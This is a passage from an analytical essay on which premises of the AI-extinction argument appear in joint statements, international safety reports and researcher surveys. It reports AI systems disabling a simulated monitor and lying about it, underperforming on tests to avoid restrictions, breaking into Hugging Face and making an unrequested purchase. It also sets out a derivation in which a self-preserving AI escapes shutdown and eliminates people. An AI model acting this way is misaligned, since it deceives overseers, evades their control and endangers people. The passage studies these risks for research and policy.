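Most of the premises examined so far come from scientists writing alone or with a few colleagues. Since 2023 the same scientists have also signed open letters and helped write long reports for governments. These joint texts contain far fewer premises than the individual papers, and one of the best known contains only the argument's conclusion.

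### The pause letter and the extinction sentence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its main claims are about the present, namely that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Superintelligence comes up only in a question about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

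The letter does not explain why a machine would replace anyone. A footnote cites works that do, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible*, and a paper on reward by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. It also lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors criticized language models for harms unrelated to superintelligence. They publicly rejected the letter within days.

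By 5 May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures. Omohundro and Soares signed it, as did Bengio, Russell and Barto. Other signatories included Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has since forecast only modest economic gains from AI.

In late May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

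The sentence mentions an outcome but not its cause. One signatory might fear a superintelligence that seeks power, while another might fear a terrorist who uses a fairly ordinary AI system to design a virus. The second scenario doesn't require superintelligence, self-improvement or a machine with goals of its own.

### Red lines and a proposed ban

Bengio, Russell and Yao have also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and unduly increasing its own power. The red lines therefore include self-improvement and common subgoals as behaviour to forbid. Forbidding such behaviour implies that it is possible, but not that it is likely or that most goals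 lead to it. In Venice that September, the participants wrote that AI surpassing human intelligence was likely within decades, and that losing control of it could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among the signers. A short preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction but does not argue for any of them. The demand does not depend on such arguments, because it puts the burden of proof on the companies. People could sign without believing that superintelligence would be hostile, either because they want evidence that it would be safe or because they object that the public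 never agreed to it.

### The *Science* paper

Before 2026, the joint text closest to a full argument was the 2024 *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues. Its authors include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as well as computer scientists. Its case for extinction has five steps:

1. There is "no fundamental reason" why progress should stop at human-level ability, since AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run in millions of copies.
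2. Developers risk building systems with undesirable goals. A malicious person could choose such a goal, the reward signal could fail to capture what the designers intended, or the training data could leave out situations the system later meets.
3. To advance those goals, a system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, or copy itself across the world's servers to avoid interference.
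4. People may be unable to stop such systems, or may already have handed important work over to them.
5. The result could be a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

Step 2 relies on misspecified objectives and misgeneralized goals, not on a claim that human values are fragile. Step 3 depends on something like instrumental convergence, but Bengio and colleagues write only that a system with undesirable goals could use money or influence, not that most goals favour them. Reward tampering, which is central to Bengio's 2025 paper with Cohen, appears here in a list of research problems, as a failure that researchers had seen "only in theory or lab experiments". An intelligence explosion gets even less space. AI's potential to "progress explosively" is listed among the ways it differs from other technologies.

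The last four steps all contain "may", "could" or "risk", so people with very different expectations can accept them. A reader who gives each of these steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, should put the probability of the final outcome at about 41%, while a reader who gives each a 20% chance should put it below 0.2%.

Bengio and colleagues describe their work as a "short consensus paper", yet their abstract notes a "lack of consensus" about exactly how extreme risks arise. They agree on how serious the risks are and what to do about them. Their proposals also suit people who disagree about the premises. For example, they want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before taking high-risk steps. They point out that this is politically workable even if people disagree about how advanced AI will become, because it is easy to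 show that a weak system is safe. A sceptic who expects only weak systems would therefore have little reason to object.

### How the International AI Safety Reports define loss of control

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked for a regular review of the evidence on AI, with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in 2024, followed by the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and a second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The reports do not recommend policies, so they can describe a premise and who believes it without endorsing it, which a letter cannot easily do.

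The 2026 edition defines loss of control as at least one general-purpose AI system running beyond anyone's control, where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The summary and glossary instead say "no clear path to regaining control", which covers different cases. If people could stop an escaped system only by switching off most of the world's data centres for a month, they would have a clear but extremely costly path, so the case would fit only the main definition. If an inexpensive way to stop the system existed but nobody had found it yet, the case would fit only the summary and glossary wording.

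Neither wording mentions superintelligence, hostile goals or world domination. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such events, adopts the main 2026 definition on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The definition is broader than that, because it would also cover an AI system that spread almost irreversibly but might do only moderate harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already noted that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". The 2025 edition gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse.

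The definition also leaves out some alarming events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, but that would count as a loss of control only if OpenAI could not stop them, or could do so only at enormous cost. The 2026 edition does not discuss the incident because it covers evidence published before December 2025.

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control in the 2026 edition:

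- Capability: AI systems can undermine control, for example by deceiving people, carrying out long plans or copying themselves.
- Propensity: the systems tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, because someone directs them to or because they are misaligned.
- Opportunity: people deploy the systems where they have enough access and permissions to do serious harm, such as in power grids or cloud computing.

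Capability, a list of separate skills that evaluators can test, replaces superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage. Propensity replaces orthogonality. The 2026 edition explains how a system could become misaligned without anyone intending it, using the same two faults as the *Science* paper. Its example of a misspecified objective is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers.

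Opportunity has no real counterpart in the classical argument, in which a superintelligence would find its own way out of confinement. Including it makes the risk depend partly on what companies and governments choose to connect to AI, a choice they can make without solving alignment.

These conditions describe an AI system that actively works against control. The gradual handover described in the previous section counts as "passive" loss of control, which the 2026 edition mostly covers in a separate section on human autonomy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda whose authors include Bengio, Russell and Song, counts both kinds as loss of control. A research agenda can use a broad definition because it needs agreement only about what is worth studying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still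 has a section on assessing the risk.

### How the reports describe disagreement

The reports give no probability for loss of control. The Singapore Consensus quotes a passage from the 2025 edition that divides experts into three groups. Some thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and some thought it had a modest probability but was potentially severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition has only two groups, experts who consider it implausible and experts who consider it likely enough to merit attention. It no longer separates out those who expected loss of control, and it drops the time limit. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the change, so readers cannot tell whether opinions moved or the drafters merged two groups. They also don't say how many experts hold each view.

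The reports are clearer about what experts disagree on: how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. These match the three conditions, so an expert who rejects any one condition can reject the conclusion. The sceptics cited in the 2026 edition argue either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

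On self-improvement, the 2026 edition cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI were to beat human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how much automated research would speed up AI, and they consider a plateau by 2030 plausible.

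The 2025 edition examines instrumental convergence more closely than any other joint text. It repeats the usual reasoning, with Russell's coffee robot as the example, and then sets out the limits of the power-seeking theorems. The theorems depend on an assumption about generalization that Thorstad later rejected, and on the concept of an AI system's goals, which researchers do not understand well and cannot directly observe.

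The 2026 edition's section on loss of control leaves out the theorems and relies on experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it. Other models did worse on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues add that models behaving this way typically failed in basic ways or were detected.

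### The texts compared with the premises

The table numbers the premises as in the first section. "Stated" means that the text asserts the premise, even in a weaker form. "Implied" means that the text relies on the premise without asserting it. "Left open" means that the text raises the premise but takes no side, and "absent" means that the text does not use it. The marks for the International AI Safety Reports cover only what they say about loss of control and AI progress, and the marks for the Singapore Consensus cover only loss of control. No text claims that catastrophe is the default outcome, so column 8 records the weaker claim that it is a real risk.

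| Text | 1. Superintelligence possible | 2. Intelligence explosion | 3. Decisive advantage | 4. Utility maximizers | 5. Independent goals | 6. Common subgoals | 7. Fragile values | 8. Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | implied | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | implied |
| Center for AI Safety sentence, 2023 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | stated |
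| International Dialogues, 2024 | stated | implied | absent | absent | absent | implied | absent | stated |
| Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024 | stated | implied | absent | absent | implied | implied | absent | stated |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | left open | left open | absent | left open | implied | left open | absent | left open |
| *The Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | absent | absent | absent | absent | implied | implied | absent | left open |
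| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | implied | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | stated |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | left open | left open | absent | absent | implied | implied | absent | left open |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | stated | stated | stated | absent | implied | implied | absent | stated |

The pause letter is marked "implied" in columns 1 and 8 because it raises both ideas in questions. Asking whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" makes sense only if the risk exists. The 2025 report is marked "left open" in column 4 because it expresses doubt about what an AI system's goals are. Its mark in column 2 reflects its treatment of extremely rapid progress as one scenario among several.

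No signed joint text claims that capable agents maximize expected utility or that nearly right values lead to a nearly worthless future. The premise that a system's goals are independent of its capability appears often, but always as an assumption. Any text that describes a capable system acting against people's wishes has to assume that such a system is possible.

### Why joint texts leave premises out

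Three researchers might all believe that AI could cause human extinction but disagree about how. Perhaps one expects a misaligned system to seize power, another expects a murderer to use AI to make a virus, and the third expects people to hand over control gradually. A joint text that all three can sign has to leave out the mechanism, or list several and say that each could happen.

Each added premise also reduces the number of people willing to sign. If 1,000 people might sign a letter and each has a 90% chance of accepting any given claim, a letter with one claim gets about 900 signatures, and a letter with five independent claims gets about 590 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice, people who accept one claim tend to accept the others, so the loss would be smaller, but a drafter who wants many signatures still has a reason to leave premises out. The organizers of the extinction sentence seem to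 have reasoned this way. According to a news report reposted on Techyes, they kept it short so that as many people as possible could accept it.

The International AI Safety Reports avoid this problem differently. The expert panel and senior advisers comment on drafts, but the writing team decides what goes in. Narayanan and Acemoglu could therefore serve as advisers alongside Hinton, Russell and Yao, and Kapoor could write for the 2026 edition with Tom Davidson, who expects AI to transform society far sooner than Kapoor does. The reports keep contested premises and attribute them to "some experts".

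### What a signature shows

A signature on a joint statement suggests that the signer accepts its conclusion, but reveals little about their reasons. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute acknowledges that not all of them agreed "a hundred percent". It also tells readers who think human-level AI is hype that "that's OK", and gives them other reasons to worry. A person could therefore sign the letter and reject even the first premise of the superintelligence argument. After the letter leaked early, pranksters also added the names of a few people who had never signed.

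A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, while LeCun declined because he disagreed with its premise.

The extinction sentence gives no reasons, and later descriptions of it show how easily readers supply one. The 2024 interim report notes that researchers signed it "without explicitly referring to loss of control", while the 2025 edition says loss of control was among the concerns that led them to sign. Both can be true, since Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they feared losing control. But evidence for the 2025 claim has to come from what signatories said elsewhere.

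The texts are not independent endorsements either, since their number partly reflects the persistence of a few people. Bengio signed the pause letter and the extinction sentence, co-wrote the *Science* paper and the Singapore Consensus, chairs the International AI Safety Reports, and is an author of the 2026 paper on automated research. Hinton and Russell each worked on or signed most of them. The reports are also weak evidence of what their contributors believe. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including Bengio as chair.

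### Statements without arguments

The extinction sentence contains no premises or reasoning to check, so readers can only judge the people who signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since executives who call their product dangerous are also calling it powerful. That suspicion is reasonable for company heads but much weaker for university researchers or for Hinton, who had just left Google. An argument would have made the signatories' motives less important, because its soundness would not depend on who made it.

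The sentence is also hard to disagree with. Reducing the risk of extinction could be a global priority whether the probability were 50% or 1%, because the loss would be so great. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted to publish it because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The sentence states the stakes but not the probability of extinction.

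The organizers of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned about the most severe risks, which did not require an argument. Their preamble, reprinted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, explains that people found it difficult to voice these concerns. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A researcher who worries privately may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a list of respected names can remove that fear even if each person on it has a different reason for concern. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* notes that its staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. This mattered because false names would have made the list useless as evidence of how many experts were concerned.

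The brevity is therefore defensible as a way to start a discussion, but it does little to help settle one. The interim report similarly said that expert opinion about loss of control could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". A list of names also cannot show how many experts accept any particular premise, because that requires asking them about each premise separately.

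## How surveyed researchers rate the premises

Katja Grace's group AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers about individual premises four times. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading conferences or in leading journals to take part, whatever their views on AI risk. Few of them specialize in the subject. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

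| Survey | Who received an invitation | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six | 2,052 (1,580 after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake) | 10% |

The first two surveys are now mostly of historical interest because both came before ChatGPT. AI Impacts published the fourth only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that survey's main results but not the answers on an intelligence explosion or on Russell's statement of the alignment problem. This section therefore relies mostly on the 2023 survey for those two subjects.

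### Whether an explosion would follow human-level AI

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One group rated the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of the 299 who rated it, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

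The other two groups had to assume that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate the chance of a further change within two years and within thirty years.

| Change after human-level AI | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times faster | 20% | 80% |
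| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Most respondents therefore expected something like superintelligence eventually but doubted that it would follow quickly. A classical fast takeoff would happen within the two-year window, so the typical respondent must have given it a 10% chance at most.

These views hardly changed over a decade in which researchers brought forward their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. The medians for the two-year window were also 20% and 10% in both 2016 and 2022, and the share who gave the written argument at least an even chance was about half in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. With around 300 answers, differences of five or six points can be due to chance. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports similar results from an older poll. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote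 to about 550 people and got 170 replies, with a median chance of 10% for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty. Among the most-cited AI authors who replied, the medians were 5% and 50%.

None of these questions quite tests the claim in the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues that AI progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after AI takes over AI research. That claim is only about AI, so it could be true even if medicine and manufacturing advanced at their old pace. The starting points also differ. An AI that can do all AI research may still be unable to do every other job, so an intelligence explosion could end before the survey's two-year period begins. A respondent who expected this might reasonably give a low chance of any further jump.

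The written argument is also easy to accept because it is worded as a possibility. A person can agree that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster while thinking it probably won't.

### Russell's statement of the alignment problem

AI Impacts also showed respondents a passage in which Russell argues that a machine's utility function may not match human values and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources. He also gives his argument about ignored variables and King Midas.

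| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Share of 1,322 respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 32% |
| A very important problem | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 13% |

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the alignment problem as very important or among the most important problems in the field. The share was 39% in 2016 and 58% in 2022, so the rise came before ChatGPT and before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. Respondents were less enthusiastic about working on the problem now. In 2023, 31% considered this work more valuable than work on other AI problems and 30% considered it less valuable, although 57% thought the problem was harder than others.

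The passage combines at least three premises: expected utility as the measure of a good decision, common subgoals (instrumental convergence), and misspecified objectives. A researcher who has watched a model exploit a badly written reward could answer "very important" because of the Midas part alone and reject the part about survival. Respondents could also agree that the argument points at an important problem without accepting the argument, and the passage does not mention extinction or a takeover. The result is good evidence that the profession takes misspecification seriously, but poor evidence of its views on instrumental convergence.

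Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 46% of researchers considered a powerful AI with wrongly set goals a matter of substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. More were this concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information (83%) and about large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%). The survey also found that 72% wanted more AI safety research. Asked about the pace of AI progress over the next five years, 34% of researchers said they would feel most optimistic if it were faster, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it stayed the same.

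### Researchers who have not met the arguments

Severin Field, who later led the interviews mentioned in the first section, surveyed 111 AI experts about AI safety vocabulary and published the results in 2025. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 57% of the sample therefore agreed without having heard of the term.

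Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind, and that his respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. He took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That may be right, but the link could run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about the subject, and people who find it silly are less likely to learn its terms. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right, and 111 people is a small sample.

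The finding affects how to interpret the answers on Russell's passage, because many respondents probably first read its second point in a single sentence, about a minute before they rated it.

### What 25 researchers said at length

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and in 2025 interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each, which allowed fuller answers than a checkbox survey. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

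Field and colleagues count only two of the 25 participants as clearly dismissing recursive improvement, though elsewhere in the paper they say all but one acknowledged the possibility. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at writing code, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects.

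They disagreed about what happens next. In 16 interviews, the participant expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be the harder part. One doctoral student pointed out that hardly anyone can recognize a field-changing idea in advance, so it is difficult to see what a model would train on. A scientist at one of the leading companies saw the change as gradual and already under way, and objected to picturing it as a single future event.

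Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Each side offered explanations for the difference. Company researchers said they had watched older objections fail one after another from the inside, and that their managers encouraged discussion of the subject. An academic said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants replied that companies which depend on investors have reason to exaggerate, and company researchers themselves acknowledged that the strongest believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These explanations are compatible, so the split may reflect both what researchers have seen at work and what they already believed, and 25 interviews cannot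 show how much each contributes.

Eighteen participants worried that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only six raised the danger that whoever automates research first will pull ahead of everyone else, which was the concern closest to a decisive strategic advantage in the interviews.

Participants agreed less about remedies, and they split over red lines for automated research. Both supporters and critics said that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, soon stops tracking the danger, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Nearly everyone favoured transparency, above all a duty for companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Half of the 20 participants with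 a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, which would leave outsiders with little other information. Chan and colleagues recommended similar transparency a year later.

### How far to trust the answers

Ninety per cent of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried. Suppose, to take a strong case, that researchers who consider Russell's problem very important were twice as likely to answer in 2023 as those who do not. The true share would then be

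(0.54 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.54 ÷ 2 + 0.46) ≈ 37%

instead of 54%. That would still be a large minority, and a bias of that size seems unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, AI Impacts offered $50 to anyone who took part, and 95% of those who answered a single question got to the end. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. In its defence of the method AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. This is reassuring about that one number, though it does not show that the answers on the premises are free of bias.

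The contradictions are more troubling. In the 2024 survey, researchers' forecast for an even chance that machines could do every *task* was 56 years earlier than their forecast for every *occupation*, although an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks. In 2023 the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% among those asked only about cases where people cannot control AI, although this narrower event cannot be more likely. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions to expose such effects. These contradictions show that many respondents have no settled figure in mind and produce one to suit the wording. Grace treats the answers as rough estimates. Large differences, such as two years versus thirty, are probably real, while a gap of five or ten points may come from the phrasing.

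The interviews have a different weakness, which is that the participants were not a random sample. Seven had written about AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions, eight came through workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten came through personal contacts or the recommendations of earlier participants. The interviewers were not neutral either, since Douglas and Krueger had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. The figure of 20 out of 25 describes people who already took the subject seriously enough to spend an hour on it, and Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus.

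All of this evidence, including the interviews, also predates the events of 2026, such as AI writing most of Anthropic's code and the break-in at Hugging Face. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help. Another 21% expected this within two years, and only 3% said it would never happen. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll was small and asked different questions, so it cannot be treated as a fifth survey in the AI Impacts series. But it suggests that recent events have not made misalignment the main worry. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% named malicious use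 as the chief danger of the next ten years and 28% named economic and political effects, both ahead of misalignment.

### Which premises the wider field shares

Ordinary researchers' views on the intelligence explosion have been roughly those in Bengio's 2023 argument. They thought an explosion was possible, but most did not expect it to happen quickly, and their concern about AI did not depend on it. In the 2026 paper, the concerned scientists' position is closer than before to that of the company researchers in the interviews and further from that of the academics. Nobody has yet repeated the AI Impacts questions to find out whether the rest of the field has changed its views too. The concerned scientists and their colleagues largely agree about misspecified objectives.

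Surveyed researchers can't be compared with Hinton and Bengio on the other premises, because AI Impacts has not asked separately whether capable agents maximize expected utility, whether slightly wrong values would ruin the future, or whether one system could dominate the world. The wider field may well reject the same premises as Hinton and Bengio, but the evidence so far is that researchers have hardly heard of some of them.

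Researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion are often still concerned about automated research. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 ranked it among the most severe risks and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. They reasoned that AI that made research only a few times faster would still worsen other risks and outpace institutions. However, a few participants, mostly academics, accepted that recursive improvement was possible but worried little about it, for much the same technical reasons that led others to doubt an explosion.

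The 2023 survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 47% of respondents thought the explosion argument unlikely to be right, and 86% thought Russell's problem at least moderately important. If the random groups asked each question were alike, at least about a third of researchers must hold both views. The minimum overlap with the 54% who called the problem very important is only about 1%, so strong concern could still be concentrated among people who expect an explosion. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, and about 140 people should by chance have received both questions, which is enough for a rough check.

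## Do the reduced arguments reach extinction?

AI Impacts asked researchers about human extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so their answers do not show which of the two they expected. The two outcomes need different arguments, because an AI system that escapes control could kill everyone, rule over people indefinitely, or kill millions of people and then lose.

### Four outcomes

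- **A large but recoverable catastrophe.** AI does great harm, but people stop it and rebuild.
- **Permanent loss of control with survivors.** People live on but can never again correct or replace the systems that run the world.
- **Extinction as a side effect.** AI systems use up or ruin what people need to live, without aiming at anyone's death.
- **Deliberate extinction.** An AI system, or a person directing one, sets out to kill everyone and succeeds.

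For Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control from laws and expert reports. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate their economic cost.

| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | 8 |
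| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | 4 |

Deviation covers losses of up to about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. In one example, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline.

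This scheme has no clear place for a permanent loss of control that people survive. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out because it was too uncertain for their method. They also used the same cost estimate to measure a scenario's severity and duration, so their graph cannot show a loss of control that is permanent but does little economic damage, as might happen if people stayed comfortable but powerless forever.

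Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two paths to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the decisive path, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her example, set in 2040, personalized propaganda has wrecked public debate, hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

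Hinton has continued to focus on the decisive path. Kasirzadeh reports that in 2023 he told CNN his worries "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms AI already causes. He did not consider Gebru's worries "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh replies that such harms could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Her claim that society cannot recover is the hardest part of the hypothesis to establish. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population recovered within a few centuries. A collapse caused by AI would be different if AI systems kept people from rebuilding, or if people had lost the skills to rebuild. Otherwise, the accumulative path leads to the first of the four outcomes.

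### The further steps

An argument that a misaligned and powerful system would produce any of the three worse outcomes also needs some of the following steps.

| Outcome | People cannot reverse it | AI can act physically | AI can do without human labour | AI has a reason to remove people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | No | Yes, perhaps through people | No | No |
| Permanent loss of control | Yes | Yes, perhaps through people | Helpful | No |
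| Extinction as a side effect | Yes | Yes, on a vast scale | Yes | No, indifference is enough |
| Deliberate extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI is to survive | Yes |

An AI could rule through human workers, as dictators do, although workers who can strike would keep some power over it. Extinction would remove those workers, so an AI that wants to keep running would first need to be able to maintain its own power stations and chip factories. An AI that is indifferent to its own survival, or that is carrying out a murderer's instructions, would not need to meet this condition.

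### How the scientists take the steps

In his 2023 post, Bengio asks only whether a rogue AI could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, so he does not try to extend the argument to human extinction.

In their 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues say more about physical means. They write that AI systems in open conflict could deploy many kinds of weapon, including biological ones, and that this would only continue existing trends towards automating military work and biological research. Their argument ends with the "marginalization or extinction" of humanity, but they do not explain what would determine which of the two happens, or how a war with such weapons would kill everyone. A reader who expects only marginalization can accept that conclusion.

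The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, by Bengio and colleagues, gives an actual derivation:

1. An AI that strongly wants to preserve itself must avoid being turned off.
2. To be more certain of this, it may be rational for the AI to end its dependence on people and then make sure they can never disable it.
3. In the extreme case, eliminating people would guarantee that they pose no further threat.

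The AI gets its physical means by copying itself and, if necessary, controlling robots. Until it can take over, it might keep to a deal with people. But Bengio and colleagues add that an AI might act early, without being sure that its plan would work, if it knew a new version was about to replace it.

The second step ends in permanent loss of control, and only the third reaches extinction. Whether an AI would take the third step depends on a comparison. It gains by removing people if

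(increase in its chance of survival) × (value it places on surviving) > (value of what people still do for it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that surviving is worth 100 to an AI that already controls people, and that removing them would raise its chance of survival from 99.8% to 99.9%. Removing them would therefore gain the AI 0.1. If their work is worth 5 to the AI, it keeps them. Once robots have cut that value to 0.01, it removes them. Independence from human labour thus lets the AI manage without people and also takes away its main reason to keep them.

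The calculation also assumes an AI that will act to gain a tenth of a percentage point. An AI that settled for being safe enough would stop at the second step. So Bengio and colleagues' argument reaches extinction only if the AI is close to a maximizer, although a much less single-minded system could take control.

Their comparison with an invasive species fits the second step better than the third, because they write that the native species usually ends up in a diminished role if it survives at all. They also point out that people are driving many species to extinction without intending to, which suggests that extinction could happen as a side effect.

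Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely instead on competition for resources between people and an agent that never has enough. This argument reaches extinction more directly than the self-preservation argument because the agent does not need to treat people as a threat. It also depends more on how developers build the AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. But the 2025 paper Cohen co-wrote with Bengio treats imitation of people as a source of dangerous goals. The two positions are compatible only if those goals could cause serious harm without killing everyone, or if the remaining risk is small.

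### Yudkowsky and Soares

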